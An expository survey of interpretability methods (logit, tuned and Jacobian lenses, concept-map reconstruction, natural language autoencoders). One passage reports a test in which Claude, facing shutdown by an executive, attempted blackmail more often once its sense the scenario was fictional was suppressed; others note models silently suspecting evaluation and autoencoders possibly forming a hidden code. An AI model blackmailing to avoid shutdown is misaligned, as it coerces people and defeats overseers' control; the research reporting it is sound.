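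Later work still uses the recipe. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) fits the same affine map with the same squared error and compares the result with candidate phrases from a language model and a vision-language model. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) fits one map into CLIP and another back, and notes that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate cones. W maps activations to image embeddings, but t is a text embedding, so even a perfect fit leaves an offset between W's output and t. If the offset is the same for all phrases, it cancels when one compares phrases on a single image. It still affects each individual score, so one cannot tell from a cosine of 0.25 for "yellow belly" alone whether the belly is yellow.

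Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's text network often ignores negation and gives some words in a phrase too much weight. So when they searched for images of a cat that is orange and not indoors, they scored "cat", "orange" and "indoors" separately and set a threshold for each.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model needs no second model to supply names, because the rows of its unembedding matrix W_U already carry the names of tokens. The logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that matrix to activations from earlier layers. At layer ℓ it computes

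softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's own rescaling step, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Because the residual stream is a running total, this is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing.

Later layers do more than add, however. They also read what is in the stream and respond to it. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write out the consequences for a small change in h_ℓ. If two blocks remain and their responses to small changes are the matrices A and B, the change in the final activation is the original change multiplied by

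(I + B)(I + A) = I + A + B + BA.

The identity matrix I is the direct path along the residual stream. A and B are paths through one block each, and BA is the path through both. The logit lens keeps only I. In a model with dozens of blocks, it omits a great many paths, which helps explain why its readings in early layers are often meaningless fragments.

The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, inserts a fitted affine map at each layer:

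softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

Training chooses A_ℓ and b_ℓ so that the result matches the model's final output distribution as closely as possible. The tuned lens is therefore the best of these methods at predicting the output from an early layer, but it can hide the intermediate steps that lead to that output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) tested the tuned lens on a question whose answer is "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step is Mars. From 38% of the way through the model, the top token was "red" at every layer, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The paper also found that in early layers A_ℓ is close to the identity, so nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

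### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measure the effect of the later layers instead of fitting a predictor. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final activation per unit of change in the j-th number of h_ℓ. They compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, over every position t where the change could occur and over every position t′ from t onwards where its effect could appear. The lens is then

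lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the paper, J_ℓ is computed from derivatives of the activation one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings. Up to the rescaling, the score of token y is (J_ℓᵀu_y) · h_ℓ, where u_y is the token's row in W_U. Each vector J_ℓᵀu_y is therefore a reading direction named after a token.

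The meaning of the names depends on the averaging. A derivative from a single passage would mix an activation's general tendency to make the model output "spider" with that passage's particular use of spiders. The average also needs to include later positions, because a model often computes something long before it outputs the corresponding word, if it ever does.

An average derivative can differ from a fitted predictor. Suppose the strength of "spider" in an activation is always 0 or 2, and a later layer writes "8" with strength 1 whenever "spider" exceeds 1. A tiny change at 0 or 2 never crosses the threshold, so the average derivative of "8" with respect to "spider" is zero. A regression of "8" on "spider" gives a slope of one half. The fitted map therefore predicts "8" whenever "spider" is present, while the average derivative retains only "spider" itself, which the residual stream carries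 forward directly.

The difference would vanish if activations followed a normal distribution. For an output g that depends only on h, Stein's lemma gives

E[∇g(h)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(h)(h − μ)],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of h. The left side is the average derivative and the right side is the least-squares slope. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this type to connect the Jacobian lens to the optimal linear readout, and works out how far the two drift apart when activations are not normal and later layers are not linear. Real outputs also depend on other token positions, and a regression credits h with their effects wherever they are correlated with h.

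### Swapping the spider for an ant

One of the paper's examples is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal before it can answer, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues took activations from the middle layers, multiplied them by J_ℓ, applied the rescaling and the unembedding, and found "spider" among the top tokens.

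Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses it. Let V be the matrix whose columns are v_spider and v_ant, the lens vectors of the two tokens. The pseudo-inverse gives c = V⁺h, the coefficients of the combination of the two vectors closest to the activation h. The intervention swaps these coefficients and leaves the part of h perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. If c were (3, 0.5), for instance, it would add 2.5 (v_ant − v_spider) to h. Making this swap at every token position changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6".

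One experiment used 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step and swapped the intermediate for a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that fits the alternative became the model's top output 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often.

The swap might change the answer directly if v_spider contains some "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap works. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17 percent earlier in the stack of layers, as one would expect if the model determines the animal first and its number of legs afterwards.

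They also asked whether lens vectors matter more than other directions that encode the same concept. For 90 questions they built a difference-of-means probe for the intermediate, using other prompts that imply the same concept. They split each probe into a part that a combination of 25 lens vectors can reproduce and a remainder, then swapped along each part:

| Swap along | Share of the probe's variance | Answers that followed the swap |
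|---|---|---|
| Original lens vectors | – | 60% |
| Part built from lens vectors | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

A small part of the probe accounts for most of its effect on the answer. The last row suggests that the rest also works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept along the lens vectors.

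If many parts of the model use the same direction for "France", swapping it for the "China" direction should change the answers to different kinds of questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this swap in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and did the same with other countries, months, animals and number words. The model ranked the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed more often when the lens had shown the original concept only weakly.

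A clear lens reading does not guarantee that the model uses the concept to produce its output. In one experiment, the model read a passage in, say, Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates in four tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the activations changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The swap affected only the question's tokens, so the model may have taken the language from the passage itself when continuing it.

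A related test rules out that explanation by intervening at every position. The model continued a fixed-width text and broke the lines in the right place, although the lens showed no numbers and swapping number tokens had no effect. When the model was asked how many characters were in a line, numbers appeared in the lens and it answered 46. The same swap changed the answer to 65. The line-breaking shows that a model can use information that the lens does not reveal at all. The results followed these patterns on nearly every trial across eight language passages and eleven line-width passages.

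The most safety-relevant intervention used a test in which a model learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Without the intervention, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The lens showed tokens such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model often stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions of these and similar tokens, explicit statements that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3% of runs, and attempted blackmail rose to 13 of 180.

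### Outside tests

Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher to write a public assessment, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. The reviewer finds the evidence for a shared working memory inside the model convincing and considers the Jacobian lens better than the logit lens for examining it. But the reviewer also considers the Jacobian lens a rough approximation that will miss concepts and produce false positives, making it good for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour but poor for confirming them.

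The reviewer expects the errors to do more harm in interventions than in readings. One reason is that a lens vector is a direction for reading a concept, so adding it to an activation can change other concepts too. In the blackmail test, removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and what it writes affects what it does next. The rise in blackmail may therefore come partly from the changed wording of the model's reasoning.

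The review also reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with J_ℓ averaged over only 25 passages. The results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated, and the reviewer counts word associations as a success despite low scores. The results on poetry and arithmetic did not replicate, which the reviewer tentatively attributes to experimental error or a weaker model. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy. If "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness, swapping one partly swaps the other, so the experiment cannot show that the model went through France to reach Paris. The timing test on Claude is evidence against this explanation for that model, but the explanation could still be true of Qwen.

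An independent replication on GPT-2 failed. It compared how highly each lens ranked the token that the model predicts next. The Jacobian lens ranked it lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium (355 million). At the remaining layer, the Jacobian lens was better by one rank (220 against 221). Averaging over 150 sequences instead of 30 changed little. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, still far behind the logit lens.

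Predicting the next token is a poor test of the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues found it the worst of the three lenses at that task on Sonnet 4.5 as well, and they count this as a strength because they want to see intermediate steps. Its poor results on later tokens are harder to dismiss, because the lens should do well at predicting further ahead. On GPT-2 small, it gave the next five tokens probabilities typically thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. Still, neither measurement checks for unspoken intermediate concepts, and models this small may compute few of them. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

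The failed replication was useful mainly for showing that token frequency can inflate a lens's score. GPT-2's final rescaling adds a constant vector, which the unembedding turns into a fixed bonus for each token. This bonus correlates at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so a lens that ignored the input would still rank common tokens highly. Subtracting the bonus at the earliest layer worsened the logit lens's typical rank from 43 to 910 and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The logit lens still did better, but most of the apparent skill of both lenses at that layer had come from token frequency.

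Another check kept only the largest 1% of the entries of J_ℓ and set the rest to zero. The Jacobian lens then appeared to perform better at 7 of 11 layers, but its top-ranked tokens across 60 prompts included only nine different ones, all filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions, positions in the activation vector that hold very large values whatever the input. Comparing lenses by rank can therefore mislead unless one also reads the tokens they produce.

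A separate experiment on GPT-2 medium suggests that part of the failure comes from how strongly J_ℓ amplifies some directions. Its strongest directions amplify their input about ten times as much as the direct path does, and they favour grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_ℓ, which moves it towards the logit lens, improved next-token agreement at every layer. At layer 12, agreement was 0.294, slightly above the logit lens's 0.275. Nobody has shown that larger models need the same correction.

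### Concepts without a token of their own

All three lenses can use only tokens from the vocabulary as names. A token is often only part of a word, so "blackmail" appears in the Jacobian lens as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". "Prompt injection" appears as two separate tokens that the reader has to combine. Adding the tokens' vectors does not help much, because the sum is the same for "black hole" and "hole black".

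The concepts a lens can name also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's includes Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. In the Qwen replication, tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared at ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of verse. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise the pun. The reviewer suspects that models with English vocabularies represent something similar, but no single English token would reveal it.

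Gurnee and colleagues extended their lens to a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, they had Claude write passages that stop just before w, averaged the activations at the last token, and computed

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is the average for that word and μ the average over all words. This is the ridge formula again, with passages that lead up to w as the positive examples. The resulting template lens names long words about as reliably as short ones, whereas the Jacobian lens gets much worse as the number of tokens grows. Because it is a fitted predictor, however, it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer as the tuned lens does. It also needs someone to choose the words in advance.

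*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which has the model propose phrases for an activation. One prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate step is "black hole". In Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens takes such tokens as possible beginnings of phrases and has the model complete them with the prompt in view. It then places each candidate phrase in a fixed text that ends with an unrelated sentence about Paris, and records the activations in that sentence. Subtracting the usual activations at those positions leaves a vector for the phrase, which the method compares with the original activation.

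To check these vectors, Gong and colleagues split 500 ordinary one-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and tested whether the vector built from the pieces matched the original word's lens vector better than any other. It did for 98.0–99.8% of the words, while simpler ways of combining the pieces did so for at most 66.8%.

On 2,400 prompts with a known intermediate phrase, Concept Lens ranked the phrase in its top ten 36.6% of the time, averaged over five open models, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Its score rose to 54.5% when a related lens replaced the Jacobian lens. These figures use a generous standard, which counts a phrase as found if it made the top ten at any of the middle layers. Most misses came from the proposal step, since the correct phrase reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases when Gong and colleagues added it to the candidates by hand. The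 proposal step also uses the prompt, so a correct phrase may come from the text. Only the comparison with the activation ties the phrase to what the model has computed at that layer.

Even with better phrases, a lens would still give a list of separate concepts. If it gives "spider", "ant", "six" and "eight" for a question about two animals, readers cannot tell from the list which animal the model has paired with which number.

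## Inverting a concept map

We can test how much a list of concept scores leaves out by rebuilding the activation from it. If the rebuilt activation matches the original, the scores contain everything the later layers could have used. Several methods fit or judge concept maps this way. However, a map can pass this test perfectly even if its coordinates have the wrong names.

### What a map loses

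Suppose an activation has three entries, h = (2, 1, 3), and a concept map has two rows and no constants:

| Concept | weight on h₁ | weight on h₂ | weight on h₃ | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow belly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| black crown | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the concept map W has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and an activation h has the concept scores c = Wh = (2, 4). The first score gives the first entry of h exactly, but the second gives only the sum of the other two entries. The activations (2, 1, 3), (2, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 4) all have these scores, and they differ from one another by multiples of (0, −1, 1).

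W turns (0, −1, 1) into (0, 0). The vectors that a map turns into zero form its null space, and the number of independent rows is its rank. The rank and the dimension of the null space add up to the number of entries in h, here 2 + 1 = 3. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries per activation, so a map with 1,000 independent rows has a null space of 3,096 dimensions.

The pseudo-inverse W⁺ returns the shortest activation that fits the scores. If the rows are independent, it is

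W⁺ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹.

In the example, W⁺c = (2, 2, 2). The lost part is h − W⁺c = (0, −1, 1), which W maps to zero. Whether the loss matters depends on the rest of the network. A later layer that subtracts the second entry from the third gets 2 from the original activation and 0 from the rebuilt one. But if real activations never varied in that direction, adding the same fixed vector to every rebuilt activation would restore the missing part.

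Adding the row (0, −1, 1) makes the map invertible. The scores become (2, 4, 2), and the original entries are h₁ = c₁ = 2, h₂ = (c₂ − c₃)/2 = 1 and h₃ = (c₂ + c₃)/2 = 3. We have no reason to expect the new row to match a concept that people can name.

### Perfect reconstruction with wrong names

If W is invertible and A is any invertible matrix, the map AW is also invertible, because W⁻¹A⁻¹ recovers h from its scores. For example, A could add the second coordinate to the first and leave the other two unchanged. The scores (2, 4, 2) then become (6, 4, 2). Subtracting 4 from 6 restores the original scores, and W⁻¹ then recovers h exactly. But the coordinate labelled "yellow belly" is now the sum of the belly and crown scores, so a bird with a black crown and a white belly could score 4 on it.

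Comparing outputs does not expose the error either, because for any invertible A, some weights on the mixed coordinates give the same outputs. Suppose the model's score for a species is the belly score plus the crown score, 2 + 4 = 6. In the mixed coordinates, the species score equals the first coordinate, so an explanation would credit all of it to the yellow belly, although the crown contributes two thirds.

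An invertible concept map A preserves all the information in the activations, but its outputs may still be misnamed. For example, an output named after one concept may be a mixture of several. Labelled photographs would reveal the mixture. Methods that find concepts without labels need some other restriction on A, such as assuming that only a few concepts are present at once.

### Finding concepts by reconstruction

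Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, find concepts by compressing an image classifier's activations and rebuilding them. Their method, ICE, takes photographs of one class and collects the activation at every position of the last convolutional layer. These activations, stacked as the rows of a matrix V, have no negative entries because they come out of a ReLU. ICE writes them as

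V = SP + U

and chooses S and P, also without negative entries, to make the residual U as small as possible. Each row of P is a concept's writing direction, and S gives the strength of each concept at each position. For a new image, ICE keeps P fixed and solves for S, and multiplying by P then gives an approximate activation. People name a concept by looking at the image regions where it is strongest.

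Banning negative entries rules out many mixtures. In the toy example, "yellow belly" has the writing direction (1, 0, 0) and "black crown" has (0, 0.5, 0.5). After the mixing that gave (6, 4, 2), the writing direction for "black crown" becomes (−1, 0.5, 0.5), which ICE would not allow.

After this layer, the classifier only averages over positions and applies one linear layer. If w holds the weights for a class and b its constant, the class score is

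mean(S) · Pw + mean(U) · w + b.

Pw therefore gives the importance of each concept, and it is the same for every image. The term mean(U) · w is the part of the score that no concept explains.

Zhang and colleagues tested ICE with 5 to 50 concepts per class on two ResNet50 classifiers, one for ImageNet and one for 200 bird species. They measured how often the rebuilt activation gave the same class as the original, and the relative error in the score of the correct class. Principal components preserved the outputs best. ICE's non-negative factorisation came close, but the gap widened as the number of concepts grew. Clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster, did worst. However, human participants found ICE's concepts easier to interpret than those from either alternative, so directions that rebuild the activations slightly less well can still be better candidates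 for names.

With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2–5%. Where accurate explanations are important, Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting this loss and using the approximate model instead of the original. The explanation then describes exactly the model that makes the decisions.

A related method, multi-dimensional concept discovery, lets a concept occupy several directions instead of one. It groups activations that lie near a common flat subspace, treats each subspace as a concept and puts everything outside these subspaces into an unnamed remainder. An activation is then a sum of parts, and because the final layer is linear, the class score is the sum of their contributions:

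w · h + b = w · h₍₁₎ + w · h₍₂₎ + … + w · h₍rest₎ + b.

This is the method's completeness relation. The toy activation splits into (2, 0, 0) for the belly, (0, 2, 2) for the crown and (0, −1, 1) for the remainder. If the class weights are (1, 0, 1) and b is zero, the class score of 5 consists of 2 from the belly, 2 from the crown and 1 from the remainder. The method also reports how much of the weight vector the concepts cover,

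1 − ‖w₍rest₎‖² / ‖w‖²,

which is 0.75 in this case.

The contributions would add up for any division of the space, even a random one, so completeness is not evidence that the names are correct. Completeness is still useful because it shows how much of a score remains unexplained. Naming whole subspaces removes some ambiguity, since mixing directions within a subspace does not change that subspace's contribution.

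### Adding the model's predictions

A small reconstruction error can change a prediction. Suppose the weights of two classes differ by 50 along some direction. An error of 0.1 in that direction shifts the difference between their scores by 5, which changes the odds between the classes by a factor of about 148. *FACE* therefore adds a term for the classifier's predictions to the non-negative factorisation and minimises

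½‖V − SP‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q).

Here p contains the class probabilities for the original activations and q those for the rebuilt ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over the classes, and λ sets how much the term counts. Pinsker's inequality turns a small divergence into a guarantee about the probabilities:

Σ|p − q| ≤ √(2 KL(p ‖ q)).

For instance, if the divergence is 0.02 for an image, no class probability can have changed by more than 0.1.

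One experiment measured a ResNet-34's accuracy after reconstruction, using only images it had originally classified correctly. With CRAFT, a successor to ICE that also uses non-negative factorisation, accuracy on the class "Train" fell to 40%. With FACE, it stayed at 100% for every class, as expected, since FACE optimises for this result. The extra term also changed some explanations. For rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first.

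Both parts of the objective depend only on the product SP. Replacing S with SA⁻¹ and P with AP leaves this product unchanged, so only the constraint against negative entries helps separate mixed concepts, and the prediction term does not. *FACE* also argues that a small divergence makes the classifier behave almost linearly around the rebuilt activation. Pinsker's inequality does not imply this, because it compares the outputs for two activations and does not limit how the output changes near either of them.

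### Into CLIP and back

When concept scores come from a second model, a second map is needed to return to the first model's activations. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (May 2026) describes a method that maps a vision model's activation into CLIP's embedding space, erases a concept there, maps the result back and checks whether the prediction changes. One of its erasure procedures makes the smallest change that sets the concept's score to zero while leaving the other scores unchanged.

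The paper compares two maps from CLIP back to the vision model. One is the pseudo-inverse of the map into CLIP, and the other is an affine map fitted by least squares to predict the vision model's activation from CLIP's embedding of the same image. To measure concepts in the returned activations, the researchers used ridge probes trained on the vision model's own activations. In images that showed wheels but no ears, the wheel probe's score was initially about 0.92. With the pseudo-inverse, the score rose to 10.6 after they erased "wheels" in CLIP and fell to −0.16 after they erased "ears" instead. With the learned map, the corresponding scores were a more sensible 0.79 and 0.84.

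The pseudo-inverse probably fails because it exactly reverses even very strong shrinking. Suppose an activation entry has variance 1, and a CLIP coordinate equals 0.01 times that entry plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. The exact inverse multiplies the coordinate by 100, so an edit of 0.1 in CLIP moves the entry by 10. Least squares multiplies the coordinate by only 0.01/(0.01² + 0.1²), or about 0.99.

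The learned map is stable but loses information. In this example, an unedited entry comes back at about 1% of its original size. Least squares also fills in whatever usually accompanies the rest of the embedding. If the remaining coordinates still indicate a car, the best prediction of the activation includes wheels. This may be why erasing "wheels" lowered the wheel score only slightly more than erasing "ears" did.

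The paper applies three checks to the learned map. A concept's score should survive the trip into CLIP and back, erasing a concept should lower its score after the return, and erasing one concept should have little effect on an unrelated one. These are the probe scores for horns and wings on selected images:

| | Horns, ResNet18 | Wings, ResNet18 | Horns, VGG19 | Wings, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
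| Original activation | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| Round trip, no edit | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Round trip, "horns" erased | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Round trip, "wings" erased | 0.61 | −0.27 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

The paper reports that all three checks hold, but they are lenient. The first and third have no threshold set in advance, and the second requires only that the score go down. Erasing "horns" in ResNet18 left a horn score of 0.42, about two thirds of the score after an unedited round trip.

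VGG19 did much worse, as the paper acknowledges. Its activations have 4,096 entries and CLIP's embeddings have 512, so the map into CLIP has a null space of at least 3,584 dimensions. The map discards the part of an activation that lies in this null space, and the return map can only estimate that part from the rest. The round trip alone more than halved the horn score and raised the wing score from almost zero to 0.33. To attribute a changed prediction to the erasure, one therefore has to compare it with the prediction after an unedited round trip.

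### Surrogates that do too much

Reconstruction can also inflate a fidelity score. ICE's surrogate turns the concept scores back into an activation and applies the model's own final layer. Someone looking at five concept scores cannot do this in their head. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should represent the reasoning a person needs to get from the explanation to the prediction. This is their reason for insisting on a simple one. They also want it to use every part of the explanation, including the importance of each concept. Their measure, SURF, predicts the model's score for class i as

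ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ,

where cᵢₖ is the score of the k-th concept for that class and αᵢₖ is its importance. Nothing in this formula needs training. SURF then reports the average absolute error of the class scores, and half the sum of the absolute errors in the class probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1.

To compare SURF with two older measures, Kumar and Ahuja used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the objects in Caltech-101, a standard image collection. One older measure was ICE's. The other came from ConceptSHAP, another method for finding concepts, and trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activation. They began with a perfect explanation, in which the concepts were the model's own weight vectors for the classes and the importances were the lengths of those vectors. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. The errors in the class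 probabilities were:

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Random importances and concepts | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate ignores the importances, so it gives a perfect score even when they are random. ConceptSHAP's surrogate gives its highest score to the completely random explanation. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed with random rows that a trained network can recover classes from meaningless scores, but that does not explain why ConceptSHAP's surrogate did so badly on the perfect explanation.

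The test also shows that agreement on the top class is a weak measure. With random importances, SURF's formula still matched the model's top class for 97.5% of the images, although most of the probabilities were badly wrong.

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to score seven existing methods with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error in the class probabilities, at 0.195, compared with 0.426 for multi-dimensional concept discovery, 0.628 for ICE and 0.878 for CRAFT. On a second task, estimating a person's age from a photograph, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the model's output by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

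This result depends partly on counting the scores for every class. ICE and CRAFT fit each class's concepts only to images of that class, so they predict the "lobster" score poorly on a photograph of a chair. This may not matter to someone who wants to know why the model chose "chair", but explaining why it chose "chair" over "lobster" requires both scores. SURF also leaves out the unexplained remainders in ICE and multi-dimensional concept discovery because people cannot interpret them, and without its remainder, the completeness relation no longer guarantees the right total.

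As the number of concepts increased, the errors of ICE, CRAFT and two other methods fell only slightly or rose, while the error of multi-dimensional concept discovery fell steadily and then levelled off.

SURF cannot check whether concepts are named correctly, because adjusting their importances can cancel any mixing of the concepts. Even the explanation that is perfect under SURF contains no human concepts, since it explains the score for "lobster" with a direction that measures that same score. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend pairing SURF with a separate test of interpretability. SURF also works only at the final linear layer, and they leave earlier layers to future work.

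### Rebuilding activations from text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace concept scores with a written description. Their method, published by Anthropic in May 2026, uses two models. A verbaliser describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study and receives the activation in place of one token in its prompt. The reconstructor is a copy of the same model up to the layer that h comes from, followed by an affine map. If z is the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of

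‖h − R(z)‖²,

with every activation scaled to length 1.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at random points and list the features a language model would use to predict the next words. They trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the activations at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. The verbaliser then wrote descriptions of new activations, and reinforcement learning made descriptions with a low reconstruction error more likely, with a penalty to keep the text readable. The reconstructor learned from the same descriptions by regression.

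They report the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. It was about 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the fraction from 0.38 to 0.71 took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors. Using the autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because each activation requires about 500 tokens of text.

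Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. They tested the final versions for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. They still think enough further training would probably produce a code.

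The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might infer things that the activation does not contain. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this. Many of the verbaliser's claims about the input text are false, such as a reference to a king whom the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for general themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming conclusions with other methods.

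The descriptions produced useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never stated this suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured rate, although the percentages are not calibrated estimates of what the model believes.

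Researchers can test a description causally by editing it and rebuilding the activation. In one example, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit references to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the steering worked only about half the time, and replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

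*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tests whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. Its authors trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one of them, they asked Claude to write false statements about the passages in the first stage:

| | Variance explained, before → after reinforcement learning | True claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
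| False descriptions | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up with almost the same reconstruction score, although one produced about ten times as many true claims. Reinforcement learning made the normal autoencoder's descriptions less truthful, but it also removed useless text. When every initial description ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

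One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the passage's last word correctly even in its false descriptions. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each normal description, which covers the last token, still reached 0.67. The false statements may also follow patterns that the reconstructor can learn to decode, much as W⁻¹A⁻¹ can undo a known mixture of concepts.

The experiment used a small model and 20,000 documents, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 generates a higher share of true claims. About 64% of its claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. However, it explained 61% of the variance, less than either Qwen autoencoder.

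## Conditions under which the true concepts can be recovered

Reconstructing activations is not enough to distinguish the true concepts from an invertible mixture of them. That requires assumptions about how the data arose. Researchers usually assume that hidden variables generate the data. For example, the colours of a bird's belly and crown, along with many other variables, produce the photograph. The variables are identifiable if every model that meets the assumptions and fits unlimited data recovers them, up to an ambiguity known in advance.

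If the concepts are recovered only up to an invertible linear map, each recovered coordinate may still mix belly and crown. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) proves recovery up to a rotation, which identifies the subspace that the concepts span but not the individual concept axes within it. The best one can usually hope for is recovery up to permutation and scaling. Each coordinate then tracks exactly one concept, but its position in the list, its sign and its units are arbitrary. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) describes the remaining steps for these unlabeled coordinates, which are to match each one to its concept and fit one regression per concept.

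Recovering the true concepts always requires some assumption. Suppose two concepts c₁ and c₂ vary independently, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Then (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2 are also independent and normal with the same variance, so it is impossible to tell which pair is the real one from any amount of unlabelled data. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, address this ambiguity by using the order of tokens. They assume that activations are linear mixtures of concepts and that each concept depends directly on only a few others, at the same token or earlier ones. With some further conditions, they prove that the concepts can be recovered up to permutation and scaling. Their algorithm models the noise with a Laplace distribution because a normal distribution would reintroduce the same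 ambiguity.

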